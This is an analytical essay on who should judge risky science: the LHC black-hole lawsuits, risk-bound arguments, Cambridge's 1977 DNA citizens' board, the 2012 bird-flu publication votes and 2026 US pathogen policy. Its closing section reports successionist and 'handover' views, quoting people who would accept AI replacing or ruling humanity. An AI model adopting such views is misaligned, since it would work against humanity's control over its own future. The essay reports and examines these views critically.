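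American agencies must study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before they take it. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), an order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, Judge Helen Gillmor held that the collider was not such an action, so she had no jurisdiction. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and was only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but said that policy disagreements belonged in the political process.

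The judge had herself found that the United States had no vote at CERN and had already delivered its share of the parts, so American voters could hardly have stopped the collider, no matter how many of them shared Wagner's fear.

Three appeal judges upheld the dismissal in 2010 on a different ground, lack of standing, and did not discuss the physics. To have standing in a federal court, a plaintiff needs an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reprints the ruling, which found that Wagner had shown only "speculative fear" and no credible threat of harm. The judges added that the U.S. government did not control CERN, so an order against the government would have changed nothing.

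The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *But the World Might Explode*, which opposed the suit, called it an attempt at a "judicial veto" of research. The description is fair, since an order to halt the collider would have let two people and a judge overrule 20 governments. But a veto that depends on persuading a judge is much more limited than one anybody can use at will, and how limited it is depends on what the judge requires.

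### The physicists' safety case

CERN's safety case relied heavily on natural collisions. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Earth for billions of years, some with more energy than the collider can reach. KIT, a research university in Karlsruhe, calculates that physicists would have to run about a million experiments like the LHC to match the number of such collisions on Earth so far.

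This argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits something that is nearly at rest, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving fast and might fly straight through the planet. The collider's beams meet head on, so some of the products could be slow enough to stay. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed the gap with a chain of arguments, each of which matters only if the one before it fails:

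- Several physical theories predict that black holes this small would evaporate almost immediately.
- Black holes that did not evaporate should keep any electric charge they had. The Earth would then have trapped charged ones made by cosmic rays, and it has survived them.
- Stable, uncharged black holes might grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first. If they grew quickly, they would also have destroyed white dwarfs, dense remnants of dead stars that can trap what the Earth lets through. Astronomers see white dwarfs that are much too old for that.

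The legal scholar Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, was less reassured, because the physicists' reasons for calling the collider safe kept changing. In 1999 they said that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC could make one if space had extra dimensions. The safety case then relied on black holes evaporating, until William Unruh, a pioneer of the subject, questioned in 2004 whether they would. The white-dwarf argument used eight stars, and the data for five of them came from a single paper.

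This history is a reason for some caution about the newest argument. It also shows that physicists tested their own reassurances and abandoned the weak ones, as outsiders should want them to. By 2008 they had several lines of argument, up from one.

### What the German court required

A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from the collider, brought the most instructive case. She wanted Germany, a member of CERN, to press for a limit on the collider's energy, at a level older machines had already used, until someone had refuted the warnings empirically. She thought that, in the worst case, the planet had less than five years left. After two lower courts turned her down, she complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the state was neglecting its duty to protect her life. The court declined to take up her case on 18 February 2010 (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010).

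The judges began with a principle that favours people who warn of catastrophe. The greater the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before the state must act, and scientists must be able to rule out an apocalyptic harm for all practical purposes. If scientists are discussing a comprehensible way the catastrophe could happen, or cannot entirely rule one out, the state must take precautions and must not contribute to the danger.

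But the person who warns must first show that there is a danger to discuss. The court set several requirements:

- She must explain how the experiment could lead to the harm. Demanding that the state refute her is not an explanation.
- General distrust of the laws of physics is not enough. She must deal with the existing counterarguments at an adequate technical level, and her additional assumptions may not contradict the established knowledge of the field.
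- She may not rely on a chain of events devised for the occasion that nobody could test independently.
- The size of the feared disaster does not excuse her from any of this, even if the disaster is the destruction of the Earth.

Her complaint relied on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The judges found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) translates it. They reasoned that unless complainants had to give such an account, officials could not tell a relevant warning from a prophecy, and anyone could stop any research project by composing a warning to fit it. They contrasted her case with earlier ones about nuclear power, where everyone agreed that the radioactivity was deadly and the only dispute was whether engineers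 could contain it.

This burden of proof is lighter than it first appears, because she did not have to show that disaster was likely or estimate its probability. If she had described a coherent mechanism that physicists could not exclude, the burden would have passed to the state. The requirement of technical skill is harder for outsiders to meet, since very few people can argue about black holes at the level of a specialist, and most of those people work in the field they would be accusing. Johnson notes that the usual journals rejected a paper by Rainer Plaga, a physicist who criticised the safety case. The rejection may have been right, but a court that required publication would be letting physicists in the field decide which of their critics it heard.

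The judges also left the scientific assessment to the government, which must consider every defensible scientific view but need not adopt each one. Courts cannot settle a scientific controversy themselves. In the court's view, all citizens of a society built on science and technology must bear the uncertainty that remains at the limits of present knowledge.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

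That leftover uncertainty may be where most of the danger lies. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report giving the odds of a disaster gives them on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then the probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

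Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens anyway is just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

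Serious mistakes do happen. In the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, American scientists expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one of the bomb's ingredients. Ord and colleagues also cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. An earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State, ran for five years before anyone noticed that its safety case was flawed. TheRHIC argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without accounting for the fact that nobody could have observed its destruction. The same problem weakens the most obvious reply to Wagner, that the LHC has run for years and the Earth is still here.

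Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that the argument for its safety had only a one in 10,000 chance of failing. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster if the argument failed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a probability that low without a substantive argument.

It is just as hard to justify a higher one. Most flawed arguments for safety are probably about things that are safe anyway. The result depends almost entirely on this unknown quantity, as the one-in-a-billion example shows if everything else stays the same:

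| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster | Expected deaths among 6.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | about 6,500 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million | about 13 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 6.5 |

The formula shows that a very small published risk estimate deserves little trust by itself, but it does not give the true risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, though Mangano once mentioned a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. Additional arguments help if they are independent of one another, and Ord and colleagues commend Giddings and Mangano for offering several.

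Their reasoning might also seem to forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that no known mechanism links dropping the pencil to disaster, so refusing to drop it is just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the same worry as "Pascal's mugging". The German court's demand for a coherent mechanism is a sensible way to avoid this problem. It would exclude the argument about the pencil, but might well have admitted a better-argued case against the collider, because the theories that predicted black holes came from physicists.

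### The 120 deaths

Suppose everyone accepted a figure for the risk. They would still have to decide whether it was low enough. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined this question for the Brookhaven collider, where the main fear was strangelets. Three physicists at CERN had used the observed rate of exploding stars to argue that ten years of running the machine had less than a one in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth. They called this a "safe and stringent" limit. Kent multiplied it by the number of people then alive:

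6,000,000,000 × 1/50,000,000 = 120 deaths

This is an upper bound, and the true risk could have been zero. Kent thought the theoretical arguments against strangelets were good. But he argued that anyone who offers the bound alone as reassurance must be willing to go ahead even if the real risk is that high. He thought it clear that the government would never have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

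The leader of the CERN team called the multiplication "absurd". It does obscure how small each person's risk is, at one in 50 million, about the same as an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year. People routinely ignore risks that small. But physicists were choosing for six billion people at once, and Kent argues that a tiny chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number. Anyone who rejects this has to explain why deaths should count for less when they happen together.

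The CERN team also wrote that the machine would be safe to run for 500 million years. But a risk of one in 50 million per decade gives about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time, which is 50 million decades. Another team, reporting to Brookhaven, wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected. Both teams were expert physicists, but their mistakes were about what a risk means, on which they had no special training.

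Kent looked for a standard in British policy on nuclear waste, which tolerated at most a one in a million chance per year of an accident that might kill about five people. Scaling this limit to the world's population allows a yearly extinction risk of about 10⁻¹⁵, a limit some two million times stricter than the Brookhaven bound. He reached 10⁻²² by also counting future generations, on the rough assumption that humanity could last a billion years. Others proposed comparing colliders with asteroids, which may have around a one in a billion chance per year of causing extinction. Kent replied that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

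Kent conceded that his strictest figures might rule out a great deal of useful research, and research may save lives too. His complaint about who was deciding is stronger. Laboratories had chosen the scientists who decided how much risk was acceptable, and those scientists applied their personal standards. Kent wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and he wanted people with no stake in the outcome to take part. He thought policy should follow the majority's view on whether the loss of future generations should count heavily, whatever that view turned out to be.

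### Whether anyone can consent for everyone

None of the six billion people had agreed to the risk. But Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that ordinary life would stop if people could forbid every risk they had not agreed to, because no driver could get permission from everyone he might hit. Nozick considered allowing risky acts if those who perform them compensate the people they endanger, but compensation could not work for an extinction.

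The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offered a different answer in 2003. He gives everyone a right not to be exposed to risk, but lets others override a person's right if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A pedestrian has to accept some danger from cars because she can also drive, call an ambulance and buy food that came by lorry. Drivers don't need her consent for each journey, but she can complain if she bears most of the danger and others get the benefit.

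Collider physics meets part of this standard. The danger was the same for everyone, including the physicists and their children, so the physicists had a reason to be careful that Virginia's legislators lacked when they approved sterilising people in institutions. The benefits of basic research also spread widely. The World Wide Web, for example, began at CERN. Johnson values a life at about $5 million, a figure from economists who study the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. At that price, a one in 50 million chance of death costs each person ten cents. Science as a whole probably gives most people more than that.

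The rest of Hansson's answer does not apply well to extinction. In a fair system of driving, victims' families are compensated and people learn from crashes, but if a system kills everyone, no one is left to correct it. The exchange of risks is also unequal, since very few people will ever run a machine that could endanger the whole world. People who would have been born later lose everything and get nothing in return, unless one holds that they had no claim to exist.

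Hansson's test also applies to a system, so it cannot be used to approve each experiment separately. If 1,000 laboratories each ran a one in 50 million risk of ending the world, each could call its own risk negligible, but together they would create a risk of about one in 50,000. A fair system would need someone to set a limit on the total risk.

### A hearing or a vote

By the end of 2009, no court had ruled on whether the LHC was dangerous. Johnson thought this was a failure. If courts always decline such cases, he argued, scientists alone judge their own conduct. But if courts stop any experiment they cannot understand, anyone with a frivolous objection can use them to block research.

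The usual legal tools do not help much. Many American judges will temporarily halt an activity if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and has far more to lose than the defendant. A plaintiff who fears for the whole planet always has more to lose, so the decision depends on whether the questions are serious, and a judge cannot check the physics. Expert witnesses tend to have a personal stake, because they fear either losing their livelihoods if the collider is stopped or dying if it runs. Cost-benefit analysis does not help much either. The judge and economist Richard Posner estimated that the Brookhaven collider would produce a net loss of $100 million once he included the risk of extinction. Johnson slightly changed two of Posner's guesses and got a gain of $1.1 billion.

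Johnson proposed that judges examine how people make mistakes, a subject they can understand. They could ask how new the theory is, how many steps and assumptions the safety argument needs, whether scientists who raise doubts damage their careers, and who gains if the project goes ahead. They could make witnesses testify and laboratories hand over documents. He found a precedent from 1946. A lower court had let a coal company go on mining in a way that might send part of a mountain sliding onto a railway. American appeal judges reversed that ruling even though a fatal slide was unlikely, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds."

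Taken literally, that sentence would forbid the railway too. Johnson's questions could also give a suspicious judge grounds to stop almost any large project, since almost all involve ambition, new ideas and pressure to conform. Judges would have to ask the same questions about the people giving the warnings, who can also be proud and stubborn. But combined with the German requirement of a coherent mechanism, Johnson's approach would give a serious critic an independent examination of the defenders' case, which neither Wagner nor the woman in Zurich obtained.

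The people who feared the collider did get partial answers. CERN published a safety report in 2008, and *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert, 2008) examined the black-hole question for the German parliament's research service. But the fullest answer came from CERN, which ran the collider. Someone with no stake in the collider should have judged that answer, whether in a court or on a panel of experts or citizens.

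An equal vote on whether to switch on the collider would have helped the objectors much less, because they would almost certainly have lost. It would also have been a poor way to find out whether black holes evaporate, since most voters would have had no evidence beyond what the physicists told them. Voters have a better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. Physicists know more than other people about black holes, but they have no special authority on how many expected deaths would be justified to find the Higgs boson, and Wagner's opinion on that should count as much as theirs. If voters had set a risk limit of one in a billion over his objections, he would have had to accept it, but he would still have been entitled to a hearing on whether the collider exceeded it.

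## Citizens or experts: votes on dangerous biology in 1977 and 2012

Critics of the Large Hadron Collider never got an independent panel to question the physicists, but critics of recombinant DNA research got one thirty years earlier. This research joins genetic material from different organisms, and some biologists feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked eight residents whether scientists could do the research safely there, and their answer was unanimous. In 2012, the U.S. government asked a board of experts a comparable question about two bird flu papers, and the board split 12 to 6 over one of the papers.

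### Eight residents in Cambridge

Harvard planned a special laboratory for the work, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to do it too. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to stop them. "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein," he said, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that in July 1976, after two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous classes of experiment. The council also voted to set up a review board. The universities agreed to wait, and did so for about seven months.

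The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board's members and explained his reasons in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had urged him to mix supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he expected the partisans to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of scientists. Sullivan replied that the city faced the question only because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and that he would struggle to find knowledgeable scientists who had not already made up their minds.

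He picked the city's health commissioner, a former mayor, a former councillor, a structural engineer, a doctor certified in infectious diseases, a nurse who was also a social worker, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, and a member of a neighbourhood committee. None of the residents had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. They met twice a week for four months and ran the board like a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. In January 1977 they presented their unanimous verdict that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

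The council voted nine to none on 7 February to turn nearly all of the board's recommendations into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made laboratories follow the NIH rules, train their staff, monitor workers' health and report any unusual illness. Each institution's safety committee had to include at least one outsider approved by a city health board. A new city committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories. Breaking the rules carried a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the building. Experiments in the most hazardous classes remained illegal.

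People agreed less than the nine votes suggest. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that Vellucci voted yes only after the council had defeated his own proposal for a ban, and that he filed an affidavit to record his strong opposition. But his case got a long public hearing before he lost. Scientists on both sides respected the process, and the Crimson noted that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both gave the board high marks.

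The residents also seem to have been right. Thousands of laboratories used recombinant DNA over the following decade, and no hazard came to light. But one correct verdict is weak evidence that citizen juries judge such questions well. According to Cambridge Day, the supporters had both the better data and the more polished argument, so nobody can tell how the board would have handled a polished argument for a dangerous project.

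### Eighteen experts on bird flu

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted papers describing bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The NIH had paid for both projects, and it sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel it also managed. The panel's 22 voting members came from biology, medicine, national security and law.

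In November 2011, after more than five weeks of argument, the board advised the journals to print the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended restricting a paper before, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The advice was nonbinding, but CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that both journals delayed publication.

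In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a group of mostly flu researchers, who recommended publishing both papers in full, and the NIH asked its board to reconsider. On 29 and 30 March the members read revised versions in silence for two hours and questioned both authors. They also heard from public health officials, flu specialists, journal editors and security experts, partly in a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

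NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought that the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term and might help health officials spot dangerous strains in the wild, and that the United States would lose foreign cooperation if it suppressed them. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could help someone do harm soon. They also doubted that disease surveillance at the time could make much use of the findings.

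Eighteen specialists read the same manuscript, questioned its author and still disagreed about it. They disagreed partly about values, such as how much foreign goodwill is worth. But whether the paper would enable someone to misuse the research is a question of fact, and their expertise had not settled it. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board, said that even the 12 were uneasy about how dangerous Fouchier's virus really was.

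Two members objected to the hearing itself. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted no, said he had too little time to assess new data that nobody had peer-reviewed. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher, wrote to the NIH that the presentations were one-sided and favoured publication. The NIH official in charge of the board disagreed. Another concern was that many members depended on NIH grants. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who supported publishing both papers, admitted that the thought of displeasing the agency had crossed his mind, but said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

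The board also had too few options. The director of the NIH, Francis Collins, told members that export controls and freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly, which left full publication or none. Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred controlled access. Swedes who wanted to keep nuclear power had the same problem in 1980, when no option on the ballot offered it. Two thirds of the board preferred publishing to suppressing, but nobody knows how many preferred publishing to the board's own earlier advice.

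Osterholm argued mainly that publication could not be undone, and kept saying "You can't unring a bell". The board could have reconsidered a refusal every year, but it could never withdraw a published method. As with nuclear power, this irreversibility favours a higher voting threshold for approval unless delay would also kill people, as it might have if a natural bird flu pandemic was coming. A three-quarters rule would have stopped Fouchier's paper. Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t* that the government accepted the majority's advice on 20 April.

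The two boards also reviewed the research at different stages. Cambridge asked its residents before the universities did the experiments, so the residents could attach conditions. The experts first saw the bird flu work when the viruses already existed and journals were waiting to publish, a point Relman called "the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute".

### The unilateralist's curse

If the board had voted to suppress Fouchier's paper, another team could still have repeated the work in a country where American advice counted for little. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several independent actors can do something alone, a harmful act tends to happen because whoever is most optimistic about it can go ahead. This is true even if all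 of them mean well, unlike the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who want a disaster.

Suppose five laboratories each consider a project that would do harm, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With 20 laboratories it is 88%, even though each is as careful as before, because it takes only one laboratory's mistake for the project to go ahead.

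Now suppose that nobody may proceed unless three of the five agree. The harmful project goes ahead only if three, four or five laboratories make the mistake together, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9%. A vote among the laboratories cuts the risk by a factor of nearly 50.

Good projects need the same calculation. If each laboratory also has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a beneficial project harmful, the results are:

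| Laboratories that must agree | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five laboratories to agree does not remove the curse, because the most pessimistic laboratory then decides. One mistaken refusal can block a good project as easily as one mistaken approval could previously allow a bad one. Someone who thinks a released pathogen would be far worse than a lost vaccine may accept the risk of blocking good projects.

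Like Condorcet's theorem, these figures assume independent errors. If the five laboratories always make the same mistake, the harmful project has a 10% chance of going ahead under any of the three rules. Even a small chance of shared error raises the risk considerably. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a common error misleads everyone, and each laboratory also makes enough independent errors to bring its total error rate to 10%. The three-of-five rule then lets the harmful project through about 5% of the time, nearly six times the figure for fully independent errors. The bird flu board was exposed to this problem because its members read the same two manuscripts and heard the same speakers.

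Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse without a formal vote. Actors can pool their evidence before anyone moves. Someone tempted to act alone can treat the others' restraint as evidence against the idea, or defer to the group's judgement or to an institution that everyone recognises. They concede that dissidents acting against the wishes of their contemporaries brought about much of what people now call progress. A rule of deference would have held back those dissidents as well as reckless actors.

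All this assumes that the group includes everyone who could act. Even if Cambridge had banned recombinant DNA research outright in 1977, Harvard's biologists could have moved their work to a town that allowed it.

### Experts as guardians

The case for deciding together leaves open who should take part. The political scientist Robert Dahl addressed this question in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He argued that Americans had in practice left decisions about nuclear weapons to a small circle of officials and specialists, without ever properly deciding to do so. He called rule by such people guardianship, after the guardians who govern Plato's ideal city.

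Dahl thought guardians would deserve the job only if they knew what is good for everyone, wanted to bring it about, and knew how to do so. Technical training helps only with the third. Whether to threaten millions of foreign civilians to protect one's own is a moral question, and a weapons physicist has no special skill at answering it. Specialists may even be worse at such decisions, which require weighing many considerations outside their field.

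Dahl acknowledged that ordinary voters did not understand nuclear strategy, and he considered their ignorance a serious problem for democracy. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) he proposed that about 1,000 citizens, chosen by lot, study an issue for perhaps a year and then announce their conclusions. Recent proposals for a citizens' assembly on AI share this idea. The Cambridge board resembled the body Dahl proposed, but it was smaller and its members were hand-picked.

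Dahl's argument applies well to the part of the bird flu decision that involved weighing foreign goodwill and better surveillance against the chance of an attack. Imperiale's candour about his funding also supports Dahl's doubt that guardians will always want what is good for everyone. The argument applies much less to whether Fouchier's virus was dangerous, because a citizen would have needed a virologist to explain both the question and the answer.

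Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, make a similar complaint about the academic study of human extinction, a field in which they both worked. They argue that the field grew out of a rare combination of beliefs: transhumanism, the view that there is value in exploring ways of life beyond the human; total utilitarianism, which aims at the largest possible sum of well-being; and a strong form of longtermism, on which the far future can outweigh the needs of people alive today. These beliefs affect even the definition of a catastrophe. Most people would probably find it odd that, under Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

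Cremer and Kemp support their view that the outlook is unusual with a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Neither survey measured public opinion, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises if asked. Their claim that the combination is a fringe position is plausible but mostly untested.

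They do not infer that the outlook is false, but they worry that a small, well-funded group's values settle which dangers researchers study and which remedies they recommend, and that some of those remedies, such as Bostrom's wearable surveillance devices, are themselves dangerous. They want researchers to find out the public's intuitions about extinction and the far future, and to offer strong arguments whenever they set those intuitions aside. They also want policy to come from deliberation, in which citizens discuss a question before they judge it.

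By the standard they use, which comes from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, neither board was democratic. Landemore calls a group an elite if it has the power to decide and a random draw would be unlikely to produce it. That definition plainly covers the eighteen biosecurity advisers, and it may also cover the Cambridge board, which included a former mayor, a former councillor and several people from medicine.

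### When the public is wrong

One reply to Cremer and Kemp is that majorities, including worldwide ones, have often been badly wrong. For most of recorded history, most societies accepted slavery and kept women out of government. When the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833, only a small minority of British adults could vote for its members. If catastrophic risk policy had to follow world opinion, it might be just as badly wrong.

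The examples show that majorities can be wrong, which few democrats deny. They are a much weaker argument for trusting a particular minority, because small groups of educated people have also been badly wrong, including the eugenicists whose ideas led to Carrie Buck's forced sterilization. Abolitionists and eugenicists both started as minorities, and people living at the time had to judge from their arguments which cause was good and which was terrible. A long public hearing helps people do that, whether citizens or experts cast the final vote.

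A more specific objection comes from psychology. In the 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans how often various causes of death occur. People thought accidents killed about as many as disease, when disease actually killed about 15 times as many. They tended to overestimate deaths from dramatic, rare causes and underestimate deaths from quiet, common ones. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reported how different groups had ranked 30 activities and technologies by danger. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth.

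The experts' rankings closely followed yearly deaths, while other people also cared about whether they could control a danger, whether it frightened them, and whether it might kill very many people at once. Slovic therefore did not conclude that the public was simply mistaken. Yearly deaths are a poor measure of catastrophic risk because they can stay at zero until the year of the disaster. Lay people who worry about the worst case may be noticing something that the experts' measure leaves out, but they may also be reacting to a film they saw. Slovic noted that experts rely on intuition too when they run out of data.

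The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded from such research that governments should respond to people's values but not to their factual errors. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Dan Kahan, Slovic and colleagues answered that the two are hard to separate, because people's values influence which facts they believe. For example, a person who distrusts big companies is more likely to think their reactors are dangerous. If Kahan and his colleagues are right, officials who discard the public's "errors" will often discard its values too.

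Distorted perception is a strong objection to a snap referendum on pathogen research, but a much weaker one to what Cambridge did. Vellucci's reference to Frankenstein was the sort of vivid image that misleads people, yet the citizens' board approved the research after 75 hours of testimony. In the bird flu case, unlike in Cambridge, some of the evidence was too dangerous or too secret to publish. A citizens' board could hear it in private, as the experts did, but everyone else would then have to trust the board's account, which is the situation Dahl objected to.

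### American rules in late 2026

The latest American restrictions came from an elected president, without a citizens' board or a referendum. On 5 May 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order on biological research. It gave his science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Until the office did so, it was unclear which older rules still applied. In July 2025 the NIH announced it was suspending funding for 40 experiments, Reason (2025) reported. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long wanted tighter limits, had praised the order as a "major step", but other critics of the research were disappointed that it did not ban funding immediately.

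The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways and could do serious damage to society. A single independent body reviews projects that might fall under the ban and advises the funding agency. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

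Parts of the policy address the complaints of 2012. Review now comes before funding, and the reviewers must have no conflicts of interest. They will be officials and specialists in fields including biology, ethics and law enforcement, and they will write their own procedures. Ordinary citizens have no seat. The policy encourages research institutions to put local people on their own review committees, whereas Cambridge required this in 1977.

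The threshold for review is also questionable. An experiment counts as having the "potential" for a dangerous result only if relevant experts would expect that result with a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This spares scientists much paperwork over remote possibilities. But a pandemic could kill millions, so even a very unlikely one can matter. Adrian Kent made a similar argument about the Brookhaven collider.

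Scientists have criticized the policy from the other side. The American Society for Microbiology said the broad categories would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some people who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will make it harder to know what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

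NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, keeps projects the agency had already paused on hold until it has its own detailed requirements. The deadline was 18 October for creating the review body and 17 November for guidance to laboratories, though another clause gives agencies until mid-January 2027. NIH is also replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines on which Cambridge built its ordinance. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) set a deadline of 19 October for public comments on a draft.

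The funding ban does not cover private money. The government concedes that it would need a new statute to stop all such research by Americans, and it can only encourage other countries to follow. A company that pays for its own experiments, or a foreign laboratory with no American grant, can therefore still go ahead alone.

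## People who would let AI replace or rule humanity

Private money also pays for the most advanced AI, and several companies hope to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some of the people building it think it might kill everyone. A few say the end of humanity would be acceptable if the right kind of AI took its place. They are like the 5 people in 100 who want to switch on the machine, except some of them might call the result a success even if it killed the other 95.

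### Replacing people, ruling them or transforming them

Successionism is the view that AI would be a rightful successor to humanity, even if humanity died out. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for work on how machines learn from rewards, argued in a 2023 talk that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). That story comes from Musk and others who heard the argument, and Page has not defended the view in print.

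Vox's reporter also attended an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about building a "worthy successor" to humanity. Its organiser, the market researcher Dan Faggella, asked whether to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or consider "the cosmic questions". He described consciousness as a flame that humanity carries for now and AI might carry much further. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving, because AI learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

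Handoverism is the view that humanity will or should hand control of its future to AI, without necessarily dying out. The blogger Scott Alexander has described several versions. According to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), he seems to prefer one in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI has the right goals, then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Humans might live very comfortably under such an AI, but they would no longer choose their civilisation's direction.

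Other people want humans to become something else, by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. The philosopher Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the word "successionism" makes this group easy to overlook. Successionists would accept entirely new machines that displace people. The others want the successors to be transformed versions of themselves, and many object to successionism for that reason. Ordinary humans could disappear either way. At the New York gathering, a biologist who was excited about merging with AI said that only a select group of people would make it through the change.

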